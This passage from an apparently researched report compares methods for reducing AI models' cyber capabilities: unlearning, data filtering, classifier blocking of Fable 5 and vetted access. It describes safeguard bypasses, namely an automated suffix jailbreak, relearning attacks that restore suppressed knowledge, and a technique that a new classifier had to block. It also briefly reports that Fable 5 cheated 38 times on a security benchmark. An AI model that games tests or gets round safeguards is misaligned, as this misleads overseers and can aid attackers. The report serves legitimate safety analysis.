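| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50% | 47% | 67% | 52% |
| MMLU, computer security | 63% | 50% | 84% | 46% |

The models lost ordinary computer security knowledge as well as hazardous knowledge, although their overall MMLU scores fell little. Yi-34B lost 38 percentage points on ordinary computer security questions, more than twice the 16.6 points it lost on the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues acknowledged that CUT had removed introductory security knowledge, which defenders need at least as much as attackers do.

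Part of the damage may come from the choice of material. The cybersecurity keywords that defined what to forget included malware analysis, penetration testing and vulnerability research, all ordinary defensive work. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains little about secure programming.

Li and colleagues had collected a more suitable retain set, with text about operating systems, databases and systems programming. But CUT worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because similar text could teach the model the forgotten material again. This is a serious problem for security, because text similar enough to preserve what defenders need to know may also restore what attackers could use.

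Their experiments in other subjects suggest that the damage depends on how closely related the neighbouring knowledge is. Unlearning physics barely changed Zephyr-7B's score on related mathematics questions, which went from 34.6% to 33.5%, but unlearning law cut its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%.

Security seems closer to the second case. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection* cites measurements of the overlap between forget and retain texts from the same field. In cybersecurity, the two sets shared 27.5% of single words and 12.3% of word pairs, compared with 20.8% and 5.5% in biology. Shared words are only a rough sign of shared skill, but they make it harder for a text-based method to treat the two sets differently.

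Unlearning also did damage in biology, where Zephyr-7B's virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues still thought unlearning suited biology better than cybersecurity, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is mainly useful for attacks. They considered most cybersecurity knowledge useful to attackers and defenders alike, and suggested giving approved security professionals the original model.

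Standard tests can also miss damage from unlearning. In *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, researchers took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text the model had unlearned. A model treated with RMU had scored close to the original model on the unaltered questions, but its accuracy across MMLU fell by 28% after the change. Similarly, a coding model stripped of security knowledge might handle bug reports well except when they mention an exploit.

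### LIRA and Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

Later researchers have tried to reduce this collateral damage. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) presents LIRA, a method that trains a model to interpret a forbidden request as if it were an ordinary one, so that it never begins to produce the forbidden answer.

For unlearning, LIRA first trains a detector to recognise requests for forbidden knowledge from the model's internal states. It then freezes the detector and adjusts the model until the detector can no longer distinguish those requests from ordinary ones. A new detector may still find traces that the old one missed, so LIRA trains another and repeats the process. The detector is used only during training, unlike the classifier on Fable 5, which screens requests while people use the model. Throughout, LIRA restricts training to the way the model represents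 the instruction and penalises changes in its behaviour on harmless requests.

Easley and Farquhar turned the WMDP cybersecurity texts into questions and answers and tested LIRA on two open-weight models. LIRA reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by 21.2% on Gemma 2 9B and 22.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, and neither model's MMLU score fell. RMU reduced accuracy by 24.0% on Gemma and 18.7% on Llama, so neither method was consistently better on multiple-choice questions.

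LIRA had a larger advantage when the models wrote their own answers. It made the forbidden answers much less likely than RMU did, and its output stayed fluent, while RMU often produced strings of nonsense. LIRA also left performance on harmless computing questions almost unchanged.

That is a better result than CUT's, but general computing is easier to preserve than defensive security. A model could answer questions about databases perfectly and still have lost the ability to find a flaw like the missing length check in the C function `set_name`. Easley and Farquhar did not test whether their treated models could find or repair such flaws.

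In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tries to protect the model's handling of harmless requests in the same field. The method records the model's internal states on many such requests and finds the directions in which those states mostly vary. It then allows only changes to the model that have no effect along those directions.

In mathematical terms, let the columns of a matrix *V* be the protected directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1. The matrix *P* = *I* − *VVᵀ* removes from an internal state everything that lies along them. If the developer changes a layer's weights by Δ*W P*, then any state *h* made up entirely of protected directions satisfies

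Δ*W P h* = 0,

so the layer treats it exactly as before. States that lie partly outside the protected directions can still change. Ronchetti found that about 8% of the available dimensions captured 95% of the variation in harmless requests, at the layers chosen for treatment. There seemed to be plenty of room left for removing harmful skill.

But the method removed little hazardous knowledge. With the trained version, Qwen3.5-4B answered 3.9% of harmful requests, down from 22.5%, and still answered every matched harmless request. Its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The same method lowered Granite-4.2-3B's score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Across the four models Ronchetti tested, the score for hazardous knowledge never dropped substantially unless the score for general knowledge dropped too.

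Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing. The results for SmolLM3-3B support this, because the model almost never refused harmful requests before the treatment and still answered nearly all of them afterwards. By the definitions used here, the method built a safeguard more than it removed a capability. The perfect score on harmless requests measures only whether the model complied, so a broken patch would score as well as a good one.

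Separating internal states has a more basic limit. When a programmer and a thief send the same request, the model produces the same internal state for both, so no choice of directions can help the programmer without helping the thief. These methods can only separate requests that differ in content, such as one for a patch and one for a concealed remote-control program.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP cybersecurity scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two models. Its retain set is again Wikipedia text, so these scores don't show how much defensive skill the models kept.

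### Harmful and harmless uses of the same concept

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a test for the problem that general exams miss. The test contains 2,583 pairs of requests covering 68 concepts, and each pair asks for a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. Cybersecurity has the most pairs, with 302. An AI judge scores how helpful a model's answers to the harmless requests are and how harmful its answers to the harmful requests are. The model's separation score is the first score minus the second.

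Kale and Harris first trained each model on both harmful and harmless answers, then used one of four unlearning methods to remove what it had learned from the harmful ones. For comparison, they trained the same original model on only the harmless answers. Successful unlearning should produce a model close to this one.

On Llama 3.1 8B, none of the methods came close to the comparison model, which had a separation score of 0.62. RMU did best, with a score of 0.31, but its answers were less helpful than the comparison model's (0.52 against 0.67) and more harmful (0.21 against 0.05). Gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the harmful text, produced less harmful answers than RMU, at 0.08, but helpfulness fell to 0.22.

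RMU may work better on larger models. Its separation score rose from 0.26 on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 on one with 32 billion. But the larger model also had a higher score before this training, and Kale and Harris did not train a comparison model at that size, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap RMU closed.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about security. Its scores combine cybersecurity with subjects such as fraud and disinformation, and its harmful answers came from GPT-3.5, a much older model. Kale and Harris also taught their models these answers shortly before trying to remove them. Knowledge that a model acquired throughout its original training, alongside the rest of its programming knowledge, is probably harder to isolate.

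### Forgetting and suppression

A model may score low after unlearning because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer expresses it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of success. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts. Attenuation goes further and weakens the knowledge in the model's internal states. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forgotten material.

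Their survey covers research up to mid-2026, mainly on methods that adjust a model by further training. They find no method that reliably makes a model truly forget. They also argue that only true forgetting is an adequate defence for hazardous knowledge, because a determined attacker can recover what a model merely suppresses.

The strongest evidence that these methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it is that further training can restore the lost scores. Li and colleagues found this with CUT in 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), a strengthened form of RMU reduced a Llama model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions to 28.0%, but further training brought it back to 50.5%. Easley and Farquhar say that LIRA cannot stop someone who can retrain the model, and that it may have left the knowledge in place but made it impossible to express.

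Ronchetti reports that 100 steps of further training did not restore the treated Qwen model's score. But the treatment had lowered that score by only about one percentage point, so there was little to recover.

How much this matters depends on who controls the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so suppression protects it only weakly. Users of Fable 5 receive only its answers and cannot change its parameters. Suppression that withstood every form of prompting might be enough for such a model, and Shankar and colleagues' standard of true forgetting may be stricter than necessary.

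Li and colleagues offer limited evidence that unlearning can withstand prompting. They used an automated attack that adds meaningless text to a question and keeps altering it until the model answers. The attack overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the model treated with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500. But they tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and the treated model had lost much of its ordinary security knowledge.

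### Filtering the training data

Filtering deletes hazardous documents before training begins, to try to keep the model from learning what they contain. Knowledge the model never learns doesn't have to be suppressed later and can't be recovered. A developer can search for words that suggest hazardous content, have another model rate the documents that contain them, and discard those that score above a threshold.

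*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that filtering the initial training data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering, including attempts to restore the missing knowledge by further training. This is an important advantage over unlearning, but the results concern biology and do not show that a developer could filter out the ability to find or exploit software flaws.

Kale and Harris's experiment gives some indirect support for leaving harmful material out of training. Their comparison model, which had never trained on the harmful answers, did better than every model that had learned and then unlearned them. But all the models had already been trained in the ordinary way on large amounts of text, so the experiment did not test filtering from the start of training.

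Dangerous knowledge is harder to filter out in security than in biology because much of the dangerous skill in security is programming skill. A biology filter can remove papers on making viruses more transmissible and leave most of the field untouched. Removing exploit tutorials and malware collections would probably reduce a model's knowledge of established attack techniques, but the model could still work out many vulnerabilities from the way programs behave.

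A model needs only what an introductory C course teaches about array sizes and `memcpy` to notice the flaw in `set_name`, for instance. Ordinary code repositories contain many fixes for the same mistake, often with no mention of security. Filtering all this material out of the training data would make the model bad at C.

The filter would also delete text that defenders need. Kale and Harris point out that removing a dual-use concept from the training data removes its harmless uses too. For example, a guide to a common class of vulnerability explains how attackers exploit it so that programmers can recognise and prevent it. If the filter keeps the guide for defenders' benefit, the model can also learn how the attack works.

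Filtering also does not control what a model reads after training. A user can paste a technical article into a request, and an AI agent can find one by searching the web. A capable programming model may be able to apply the article's method to the code it is given. Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing knowledge is specialised and difficult to find or apply, which is less often true of software security than of dangerous biology.

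### Confining knowledge to separable parameters

A developer could also let a model learn hazardous material but keep what it learns in one part of the model. In normal training, each passage can change parameters throughout the model. Easley and Farquhar describe a technique called gradient routing, in which chosen passages, such as text about bioweapons, change one set of parameters and the rest of the training text changes another.

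Deleting the chosen parameters after training should then remove the material with less damage to the rest of the model. The developer could also keep them in a version for approved users. One training run would produce both a public and a restricted model, and comparing the two would show fairly directly what abilities the deletion had weakened or removed.

The bioweapons example shows the technique's appeal, but the technique may not transfer to security because the developer still has to decide which passages teach the dangerous skill. If the developer marks only exploit guides, the model can still learn about vulnerabilities from ordinary code, but marking every passage about memory errors would put much of the model's knowledge of C into the part the developer intends to delete.

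Li and colleagues tried to find such parameters after ordinary training. They tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens parameters that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. It reduced Zephyr-7B's hazardous cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 34.0%, but it also reduced the overall MMLU score from 58.5% to 41.5%. The method was designed for image classification, so a version designed for language models might do better. Still, the result suggests that ordinary training does not store security knowledge in a cleanly separate set of parameters. Gradient routing has to create such a set during training.

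### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has said that it experimented with "differentially" reducing cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4.7, meaning that it wanted to lower the model's security skill without making the whole model less capable. In principle, a developer could do this by leaving exploitation exercises out of training, rewarding success on them less, or adding training that counteracts the skill.

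This attempt is the most relevant to the Fable 5 dispute because it involved a large commercial model that programmers use for real work. It is hard to judge from the outside. The natural comparison is between Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.7 did unusually badly on cyber tests for a model of its coding ability, the reduction would be one possible explanation.

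Suppose an older model gets 60% on coding tasks and 50% on cyber tasks, and its successor gets 70% and 50%. Deliberately reducing the successor's cyber capabilities may have kept its cyber score from rising, but there are other possible explanations. The successor may have had less security training for unrelated reasons, or it may have refused more of the cyber tasks. The remaining cyber tasks may also have been too hard for both models.

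To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need an untreated version of Opus 4.7, with the same data and training except for the reduction. If the untreated version scored 58% on the cyber tasks, the treatment lowered the score by 8 percentage points, whereas a score of 50% would mean it had no measurable effect. Anthropic would also have to compare how well the two versions repair flaws, because a coding score that includes few security tasks could hide a loss of defensive ability.

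Heldt and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 succeeded in more attacks than repairs on the same known flaws. This does not show that Anthropic's experiment harmed defence, because Opus 4.7 may have been weaker at these repairs even without the experiment. But the comparison gives no sign that Anthropic had produced a model good at repair and poor at attack.

Anthropic chose blocking over removal for Fable 5. Its later models do not seem to have lost much security skill, since Opus 5.5 ranked first on CWE-bench and Opus 5 had a high attack score in Heldt and colleagues' private environments. These results do not rule out some reduction, because an untreated version might have scored higher.

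### Knowledge questions and working agents

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from multiple-choice questions, which are cheap to run and easy to score. Testers usually check which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability. The model does not have to write a program or correct its mistakes.

Li and colleagues warned that these questions can miss dangers that appear only when a model carries out a whole task. They expected low-scoring models to lack knowledge that an attacker needs, but did not expect every high-scoring model to be dangerous, since some might be unable to combine that knowledge into a sequence of steps. The measure is also coarse. In their tests, GPT-4 scored 51.8% on the cybersecurity questions and the much smaller Zephyr-7B scored 42.9%, although the two were 25 points apart on MMLU.

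It is also less safe to assume that a low score means little danger for an agent, which can open the source code, run the program, look up an unfamiliar function and try again after an error. An agent could forget the name of every well-known hacking tool and still notice that nothing limits the length of a customer's name. It could then confirm the mistake by running the program with a longer name, without having read about that type of attack.

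Unlearning may also lower a model's multiple-choice score more than its underlying skill, or the reverse. RMU makes a model less confident in its next token, which can be enough to push its choice of letter towards chance. Ronchetti's Qwen model, by contrast, refused far more harmful requests but could still pick nearly as many correct answers from a list. An attacker who had narrowed a problem to a few possibilities could still use such a model to choose among them.

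Defensive skill needs a practical test for the same reasons. A model's MMLU score is weak evidence of whether it can search a large codebase, and its willingness to answer harmless questions is no evidence of whether its patches work. The experiments with CUT, LIRA, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning and ConceptGuard did not compare the original and treated models on finding unknown flaws or writing patches that withstand new attacks, so their results cannot confirm or refute Moussouris's claim.

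## Blocking requests instead of removing the capability

Anthropic uses a classifier to block requests on Fable 5. This has a practical advantage over removing the capability, because the company can retrain the classifier in weeks and switch it off for approved users. But the classifier has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and in security the two often look alike.

### What happens to a flagged request

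Anthropic released the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two stages of screening. First, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe runs on all traffic and passes on any conversation that seems to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the conversation, and the results from both stages determine whether the system blocks it. The probe presumably saves money, since running a second language model on every conversation would be expensive.

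Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

When the system blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 may also refuse, for instance if the user asks for an exploit.

In June Anthropic hid Fable 5's safeguard against helping other developers build frontier models, then changed its mind and made it visible, like those for cybersecurity and biology. In a statement that Willison quoted, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block very few harmless requests. By this reasoning, telling users about each fallback pushes the developer towards a broader block that stops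 more harmless requests.

None of this changes the underlying model. Fable 5 uses the same one as Mythos 5, and Fable 5.1 uses the same one as Mythos 5.1. Testing a Mythos model without cyber safeguards therefore measures what its Fable counterpart could do if the classifiers didn't block it. In one such test, Anthropic gave the Mythos models a set of crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and told them to write an exploit that could read and copy a secret. The test left out some of the browser's defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 245.

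With the safeguards on, Fable 5.1 does about as well on cyber tests as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently flag the requests and Opus 4.8 answers them instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. But that conclusion holds only for requests that the classifiers catch.

### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the rules behind its cyber classifiers, which divide security work into four categories.

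| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, programs that wipe disks, tampering with logs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
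| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, and treat any block as a probable error |

The categories depend mainly on how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware is very useful to criminals and almost useless to the companies they attack, while fixing a known flaw mostly helps defenders.

Anthropic prohibits techniques for avoiding detection and for moving data out of a network, even though they have defensive uses, because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. It also considers the target, and lists security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems separately among the high-risk activities.

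### Penetration testing and flaws that other models miss

The balance between attackers and defenders is hard to apply to penetration testing, because it depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. Neither the classifier nor the model can confirm these facts from the conversation, since a contract pasted into it could be forged. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

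Anthropic therefore blocks all penetration testing on Fable 5, including legitimate work. A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem, because the conversation does not contain the information needed to tell which requests are legitimate.

In July, Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, while letting it find the rest. The company reasoned that if many models can already find a flaw, defenders gain from having Fable 5 find and fix it. This applies the baseline *A₀*, what attackers can already do with free tools, to individual flaws.

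But it is often impossible to tell from a request which kind of flaw the answer will contain. A user who asks Fable 5 to review the invoice program will learn of a missing check that almost any model would notice. The same request about a web browser might reveal a flaw that no other model has found. The classifier can also examine the answer, but it would have to estimate whether other models would have missed the flaw, and the right estimate changes whenever somebody releases a better model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it then, when no other tool could, would have given attackers something new, but a model that finds it today does not, because every scanner detects it.

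The rule also stops defenders from using the stronger model to find flaws that other models miss. Defenders would most want help with these flaws, because their existing tools have probably missed them too. When Opus 4.8 takes over the search, the defender learns only of flaws that a widely available model can find. Whether the rule is worth this loss depends on how soon attackers will get an equally good model elsewhere and how quickly the defender could install a fix.

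In September Anthropic adopted a simpler rule. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which computers run. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code and have to work from the binary, while defenders usually have both.

A classifier can detect this difference directly, which makes the rule much easier to apply, but the difference is only a rough guide to intent. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, and a company that wants to check a product it has bought often has only the binary. Anthropic blocks searches of binaries even though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for them.

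### The safety margin

Some requests are hard to classify even with clear rules. A classifier in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer chooses how high that likelihood must be before the request is blocked. For Fable 5, Anthropic set this threshold so low that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. These make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger than in any earlier release. Much of the low-risk category falls inside the margin, so Anthropic blocks many requests that do not particularly worry it.

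To illustrate the downside of a wider margin, suppose users send 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The developer can choose between two settings.

| | Narrower margin | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 5% | 15% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 999 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
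| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 149,850 |

The wider margin blocks 9 more harmful requests and 99,900 more harmless ones, or 11,100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even with the narrower margin, 98% of blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

The wider margin may still be the right choice. It reduces missed harmful requests from ten to one, and if one of the nine extra requests it blocks would have led to an attack on a hospital, many people would accept thousands of interruptions to prevent it. The fallback also makes each mistaken block less harmful, since the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. But if attackers could get the same answers from another model, blocking those nine requests achieves very little.

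Even a classifier with a low error rate is likely to block a frequent user at least once. If it blocked 5% of harmless requests at random, someone who sent 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one block. At 15%, the chance would be 96%. In practice, blocks fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, rather than at random.

A developer can also look for misuse after the model has answered, without blocking anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system that has been running since June. After each response, Claude writes a short assessment of whether the conversation involved harmful activity. The user does not see it, and Anthropic can investigate flagged conversations later. On Fable 5, the system identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier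 had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work, though Anthropic may keep the conversation longer. However, a harmful answer reaches the user before anyone reviews it.

### Blocked defensive work at the launch

Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure counts every fallback, including justified ones. The figure is therefore an upper limit on disruption across all sessions, not a false-positive rate.

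The average is also a poor measure of what happens in security work, because most people use Fable 5 for something else. Suppose, as another hypothetical, that 2% of all sessions concerned security and all of them fell back to Opus 4.8. Security users would never get a full session with Fable 5, but their sessions would add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically sent his routine tasks to Opus 4.8. The tasks involved incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics (examining computers for traces of an attack). Anthropic's July list classifies incident response as benign use. If Lee's results were typical, the classifiers were reacting to the subject of cybersecurity and blocking work that Anthropic meant to allow. But these were one person's first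 tests, and CSO said broader testing would have to confirm them.

A larger test suggests that Fable 5 was less likely to refuse requests to repair code. Compagna (2026) tested the model on 200 real-world vulnerability-fixing tasks for the security company Endor Labs and reported the results in *Claude Fable 5* a day after the launch. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) adds that the model took on all 200 without a safety refusal. This fits Amazon's finding that Fable 5 would repair code it had refused to review. However, Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the requests, since a fallback is not a refusal.

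Fable 5 scored 59.8% for working code in this test but only 19.0% for security. The model also had a record number of timeouts, and the testers confirmed 38 instances of cheating, so it would be a mistake to attribute the low security score to the safeguards.

Anthropic's standard refusal tests also provide little evidence about the classifiers, because Anthropic ran them without the additional safeguards it uses in public. The tests measure how readily the model itself refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these requests through the programming interface and 0.59% on Claude's website. These very low rates suggest that most mistaken blocks on Fable 5 come from the classifiers. Models can refuse more often in practical security work, as the two Codex agents did in BountyBench.

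### The classifier of 30 June

Lee and Compagna tested Fable 5 before Anthropic added the classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often.

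Anthropic's own tests raise doubts about how much the change improved security. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration.

When the new classifier blocks a request that uses Amazon's technique, it sends the request to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. The block therefore protects anyone only if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models and unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. If so, the clearest benefit of the new classifier was political, since the Commerce Department lifted the export controls once the classifier was in place.

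### Moussouris's criticism and Anthropic's answer

Moussouris responded in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She welcomed the return of both models. But she had predicted in June that "fixing" such bypasses would slow defenders down, and she said the new classifier had done that. She wrote that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence.

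Much of her case is that the safeguards burden defenders more than attackers. Attackers can turn to open-weight and foreign models, while a defender whose request the classifier flags has to use a weaker model. She expects that most of the organisations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also thinks other US developers will adopt oversensitive safeguards because they fear the government will otherwise single them out for export controls.

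She compares the situation with the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and software companies shipped weak encryption that attackers could break. The comparison makes the fallback sound worse than it is, because weak encryption left users exposed without their knowledge, while a programmer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 sees a notice and still gets help from a capable model.

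Moussouris would keep some safeguards and drop those most likely to obstruct defenders or raise computing costs. She doesn't measure how much defensive work the classifiers block, and relies mainly on Anthropic's admission. She also says a question about bee flatulence set off the biology safeguard, and suggests that security work must fare even worse. This inference is weak because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch but never intended to block all security work.

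Anthropic does not appear to have answered her directly, but it has defended the general approach. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), it argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It preferred to release the model with a broad block and narrow it later.

The same post announced such a change for biology. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The change supports Anthropic's claim that it meant the broad blocks to be temporary, but it did not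 help people who work in security.

### Changes to the cyber safeguards in September

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that, from 1 September, people who use the new model in Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching binaries for flaws still trigger the fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the frequent interventions were a major criticism among developers, and that Anthropic had said in June it was starting conservatively.

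The 60% figure combines two changes. Anthropic made the classifiers better at recognising harmless work, and it also began to allow searches for flaws in source code, some of which it had previously meant to block. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, although blocking a search that the old rules prohibited was not an error under those rules. It is also unclear whether the "previous safeguards" used for comparison included the classifier of 30 June. If they did, part of the improvement only reversed the increase in blocked coding requests that came with that classifier.

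Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 while it works on the classifiers, because the model has greater cyber skill. It says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

To measure the effect on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the sessions that were purely defensive under its rules, such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and another Claude model, Sonnet 5. In a separate sample of searches for vulnerabilities, Fable 5.1 blocked defensive searches less often than Fable 5 and about as often as Opus 5. In a third test, Fable 5.1's classifiers still caught essentially all the examples of harmful use.

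The samples come from real work, so they are more informative than invented test questions. But Anthropic wrote the rules, trained the classifiers and chose the model that graded the sessions, so the results mostly measure how well the classifiers follow the company's own definition of defence. That definition puts penetration testing in a category Anthropic intends to block, so a professional tester who loses access to Fable 5.1 for a whole day is not counted as a false positive.

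Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on coding tasks, give a rough idea of how much the remaining blocks reduce general coding performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%, and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable 5.1's benchmark results because weaker models completed some of the tasks in its place. If the safeguards account for the whole difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, they removed more than half of the new model's lead over Opus 5 on this test.

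## Keeping the capability and restricting its users

A developer cannot confirm from a conversation that a penetration tester has the system owner's permission. It can instead keep the model's full security skill, vet users beforehand, and loosen the safeguards only for those it approves.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company would soon introduce tiered access of this kind for people working on cyber defence. The argument for it is that the context of a request reveals more about its purpose than the content does. The context includes whether the person works for a known firm, whether the system's owner has agreed to a test, and who will receive the findings.

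### What vetting has to get right

The approach fails if developers can't check these facts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets the terms of its access scheme, requires individuals to show a government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. This is good evidence of an applicant's identity but weak evidence of their authority to test a particular system, which changes with every job. A company's own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and Anthropic seems to take this largely on trust. A verified tester could still use the model on a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Verification does make this riskier for the tester, since Anthropic and the police would know who they are and Anthropic could ban them.

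Restricting access also depends on approved users staying honest and keeping their accounts secure. An employee can misuse the company's access, or a criminal can steal it. Even an honest user may run an agent that breaks into systems outside the assigned job. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from both misuse and misalignment. Vetting users does not address misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its user's intentions.

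Finally, enough defenders have to qualify for access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, Glasswing had about 200 members, including those it was inviting.

Admitting more defenders makes it harder to keep every account safe. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one such case in a year is

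1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 5,000 organisations, it is over 99%. A developer that admits thousands of organisations therefore has to plan for some of them to fail, by monitoring what they do and giving most of them less than the full capability. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users would be enough alone.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's nearly 50 initial Glasswing partners included Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

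On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The new members included Samsung, SK Hynix, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, as RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* reports.

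Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the real effect to be at least five times larger, because its survey covered only some of the partners. The survey drew on 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings differently, so the total is rough. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws a public model would have found, but it gives some idea of what defenders could have lost if Anthropic had removed this capability from Mythos.

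Glasswing left out most security firms and nearly all independent researchers. They could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic started in April alongside Claude Opus 4.7 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*). That program loosened the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos.

### The Cyber Verification Program

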